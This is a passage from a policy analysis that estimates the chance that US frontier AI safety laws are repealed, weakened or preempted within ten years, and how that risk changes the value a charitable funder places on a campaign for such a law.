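The effect of public attention is less clear. Ragusa's model of repeal included the share of Americans who call an issue the country's most important problem, and he thought health care's low ranking would help protect the 2010 law. Freitas-Groff also found that policies with more news coverage were less likely to persist. This evidence suggests that growing interest in AI endangers AI laws, but that interest may come with support for regulation. Bonatesta (2026) reported in *Voters favored limiting data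 center development* that voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local data center contests in November 2026, approving five full bans and 12 partial ones. This is only weak evidence about safety laws, since someone who opposes a data center nearby may have no view on model audits.

Fast technical change probably raises the risk of amendment. Suppose a law covers every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, and within four years 60 small developers are training models above that threshold. Lawmakers might sensibly raise the threshold so that the law again covers only the most dangerous models, but opponents could use the same bill to remove the law's audit requirements. Researchers would find the amendment hard to classify, because a higher threshold looks like a weakening even if the law still covers the models it was written for.

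Technical change could also make the risk of repeal peak earlier. In The Christian Science Monitor, Ragusa attributed the ten-year peak to the time lawmakers need to see how a law works and find its flaws. The chance of repeal in a given Congress falls to 4% by about 40 years. If an AI law's flaws appear in three years rather than ten, the peak may come sooner. The short AI record is consistent with this, since Colorado replaced its act after two years and the federal executive actions lasted less than that.

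The risk of repeal may matter less to a funder if the most dangerous period for AI falls in the next few years, because a law could provide most of its benefit before that risk usually peaks. This holds only if the law's duties start early, unlike those in New Zealand's tobacco law or Colorado's AI Act.

### Ten-year estimates

The percentages below are all judgments about what will happen to a new US frontier AI law with organized opponents in the ten years from the end of 2026. Each law is counted only under its worst outcome in that period, so a law that is weakened and then repealed appears only under full repeal.

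| Type of law | Outcome | Low | Central | High | Evidence with most influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State statute | Full repeal | 2% | 5% | 20% | Close referendums (low), soda taxes (high) |
| State statute | Weakening | 10% | 25% | 45% | Federal programs, Colorado's AI Act |
| State statute | Override | 5% | 20% | 50% | Recent bills in Congress |
| State statute | Any reversal | 10% | 40% | 70% | |
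| Federal statute | Full repeal | 2% | 5% | 15% | Federal programs, major repeal drives |
| Federal statute | Weakening | 15% | 40% | 60% | Affordable Care Act, Dodd–Frank, clean-energy credits |
| Federal statute | Any reversal | 10% | 25% | 45% | |
| Executive order | Full repeal | 25% | 65% | 80% | All orders (low), contested orders (central and high) |
| Executive order | Weakening | 5% | 10% | 20% | Amended and superseded orders |
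| Executive order | Any reversal | 30% | 70% | 90% | |

The rows for any reversal count every full repeal and override but only half of the weakened laws, because four of the nine weakened measures in the earlier sections had lost most of their effect. These totals are rounded to the nearest 5%. Federal statutes and executive orders have no row for override because no higher level of government can override them. The high total for a state law combines the high figure for override with the central figures for repeal and weakening.

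For full repeal of a state law, the low estimate comes from close referendums, at about 0.2% a year, or 2% over a decade. Federal programs ended at about 1% a year, or 10% over a decade. The central estimate is between the two, at 5% over a decade, because companies would mainly seek a weaker law or a federal override rather than full repeal. Democrats have also led most of the push for these laws in California and New York, and Bonatesta reported that they will control a majority of state legislative chambers for the first time since 2010. The high estimate is the soda-tax result after the small-sample correction.

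Congress seldom repeals a whole statute, so the central estimate for full repeal of a federal law is also 5%. The high estimate is based on a one-in-three chance that the law provokes a fight like the one over Prohibition or the Affordable Care Act. Multiplying that by the 40% chance of repeal drawn from the three repeal drives gives 13%, which is rounded up to 15%.

Weakening is the greater danger for a federal law. The Affordable Care Act, Dodd–Frank and the clean-energy credits were all significantly weakened within eight years, while the CHIPS Act has not been. Scheffler (2024) described today's Affordable Care Act as "far more modest in its scope and effects" than the one Congress passed. These four laws are well known partly because opponents attacked them, so the central estimate for the chance of weakening is 40%, well below the three in four seen here.

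A federal AI safety law would be easier to weaken if it left an agency to set its main duties, because Congress can overturn agency rules through disapproval votes. Brugger (2026) reported in *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* that the Trump administration had been submitting Biden-era actions to Congress as rules so that Congress could overturn them. The 0.04% cancellation rate for rules since 1996 therefore probably understates the future risk to a contested AI rule.

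For an executive order, the central figure is a 64% chance of revocation, which depends on elections. New presidential terms begin in January 2029 and January 2033. If the issuing president's party has an even chance of losing each time, there is a 75% chance that the other party wins at least once. Multiplying this by an assumed 85% chance that a president from the other party would revoke the order gives 64%. The low figure instead uses the average rate at which the next president undid orders, 11%, and applies it to two and a half terms.

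### The chance of a federal override

No reference class helps much in estimating the chance that a higher level of government will override a law. Four states have barred new soda taxes but left existing ones in place. The estimate for state AI laws therefore depends mostly on what Congress is considering, which changed a great deal during 2026.

In June, a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor, to set uniform national standards. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.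 House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

By early December, the leading proposals had changed direction. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three frontier AI bills, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and noted that none would override stronger state laws. They called this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

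Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the new Congress could produce a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws. But President Trump would have to sign the law, or two-thirds of both chambers would have to pass it over his veto. Trump has pushed for a single national standard since 2025, and he could easily insist that Congress put the override of state laws back in before he signs. The central estimate is therefore 20%, even though no leading bill now contains an override.

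How much protection an override removed would depend on its terms. A three-year override would suspend a state law's benefits for three years, after which the law could apply again. An override that came with equally strict national duties would remove almost no protection. If half of all overrides were of that kind, the chance of losing most of a state law's protection would fall from about 40% to under 30%.

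### What a reversal costs a funder

If a law still in force has a 5% chance of being reversed each year, its chance of reversal over ten years is 40%. On average, it is in force for 7.6 of those years and loses 24% of its ten-year value, assuming its benefits are equal each year.

Now suppose that all the benefit comes in the eighth year, because that is when a developer trains a model dangerous enough for the law to matter. The law survives through its eighth year with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the funder loses 34% of the value. If the crucial year were the third, the loss would be 14%.

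Weakening a law sacrifices less of its benefit than fully reversing it. If each year brings a 5% chance that lawmakers weaken the law, and a weakened law keeps half its effect, the expected loss of benefits halves to 12% if benefits are equal each year and to 17% if everything depends on year eight. This assumes that lawmakers weaken the law only once, but opponents rarely stop after one success. When Colorado replaced its AI Act with a narrower one, Davis Wright Tremaine warned that xAI's lawsuit might delay the replacement too.

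The funder should also subtract the benefit of a similar law that would have passed later if the campaign had failed, because advocates often try again. In the land conservation votes that Gill and colleagues studied, places that narrowly rejected a measure later held about 0.5 more referendums than places that narrowly approved one, and more than half of the extra referendums passed.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a similar AI law would have passed three years later and then faced the same 5% yearly hazard. That law would have been in force for an average of 5.7 of the remaining seven years. Half of that is 2.9 years, which leaves the original campaign with 7.6 − 2.9, or about 4.8 extra years. (The unrounded figures are 7.62 and 2.87.) The same calculation for the other assumptions gives these results:

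| When the benefit comes | Effect after the law is undone | Value left after the risk of reversal | Value left after subtracting a later law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally over ten years | None | 76% | 48% |
| All in year eight | None | 66% | 28% |
| Equally over ten years | Half | 88% | 56% |
| All in year eight | Half | 83% | 39% |

In every row, accounting for the later law reduces the value more than accounting for the risk of reversal does, so a funder who refines the reversal rate but ignores the later law would miss the larger correction. The difference matters most when the benefit comes late, because supporters have had more time to pass a substitute.

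The later law might be weaker, though. California enacted SB 53 only a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, and SB 53 required much less of developers. If the later law had half the effect of the original, the funder in the first row would subtract 14 percentage points instead of 29 and keep 62% of the value.

### The figures that funders use

Charitable funders often measure a policy's durability differently, by the number of years a campaign brings the policy forward. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, estimated that the Clean Air Task Force had brought forward regulation of US coal plants by 18 months. Its best guess for a forest protection policy promoted by the Coalition for Rainforest Nations was two years. An analysis of animal welfare ballot initiatives assumed four years, and five is typical.

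These figures assume that the policy would have passed eventually, and they combine several corrections in one number. The 4.8 years in the example above is close to the usual five mainly because the calculation stops after ten years. Over 50 years, the same assumptions would give almost nine extra years. Freitas-Groff's estimate of at least 100 years is far higher because the policies he studied disappeared much more slowly. He has also suggested that 50 to 100 years may be reasonable after allowing for other ways a policy can lose its effect.

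A ten-year limit makes more sense for frontier AI than for land conservation, since few people would claim to know which models a law from 2026 will cover in 2046. So five years is a defensible assumption for AI safety laws. A funder who uses it should not discount again for repeal, because the 4.8 years already include that risk.

### Is any past class close enough?

A skeptic could argue that cases such as soda taxes and motorcycle helmet laws may be no guide to how often AI safety laws will be reversed. On this view, no earlier law regulated a technology that changes as fast as AI, covered so few companies, or aimed to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

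The objection is a good reason for wide ranges, but a funder still needs a number, because deciding how much to spend on a campaign means assuming some chance that the law will last. Without past cases, that assumption comes from intuition, which draws on the famous repeals people happen to remember. With no cases at all, the small-sample rule gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or 50%. Someone who thinks 50% is too high or too low for an AI law must have a reason, usually a comparison with some other law.

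Base rates can also mislead, particularly when they measure the wrong event, as in Ragusa's forecast for the Inflation Reduction Act. The estimates above therefore separate weakening from full repeal, even though there is less evidence on weakening.

The choice of reference class also affects the funder's decision less than it might seem. Close referendums imply a reversal risk of about 0.2% a year, and contested carbon prices imply about 9%. A law with equal yearly benefits would keep 99% of its ten-year value at the first rate and 62% at the second, so the most favorable class makes the law worth about 1.6 times as much as the least favorable one. A funder could easily be wrong by more than a factor of 1.6 about the campaign's chance of passing the law, or about how much the law would improve safety while in force.
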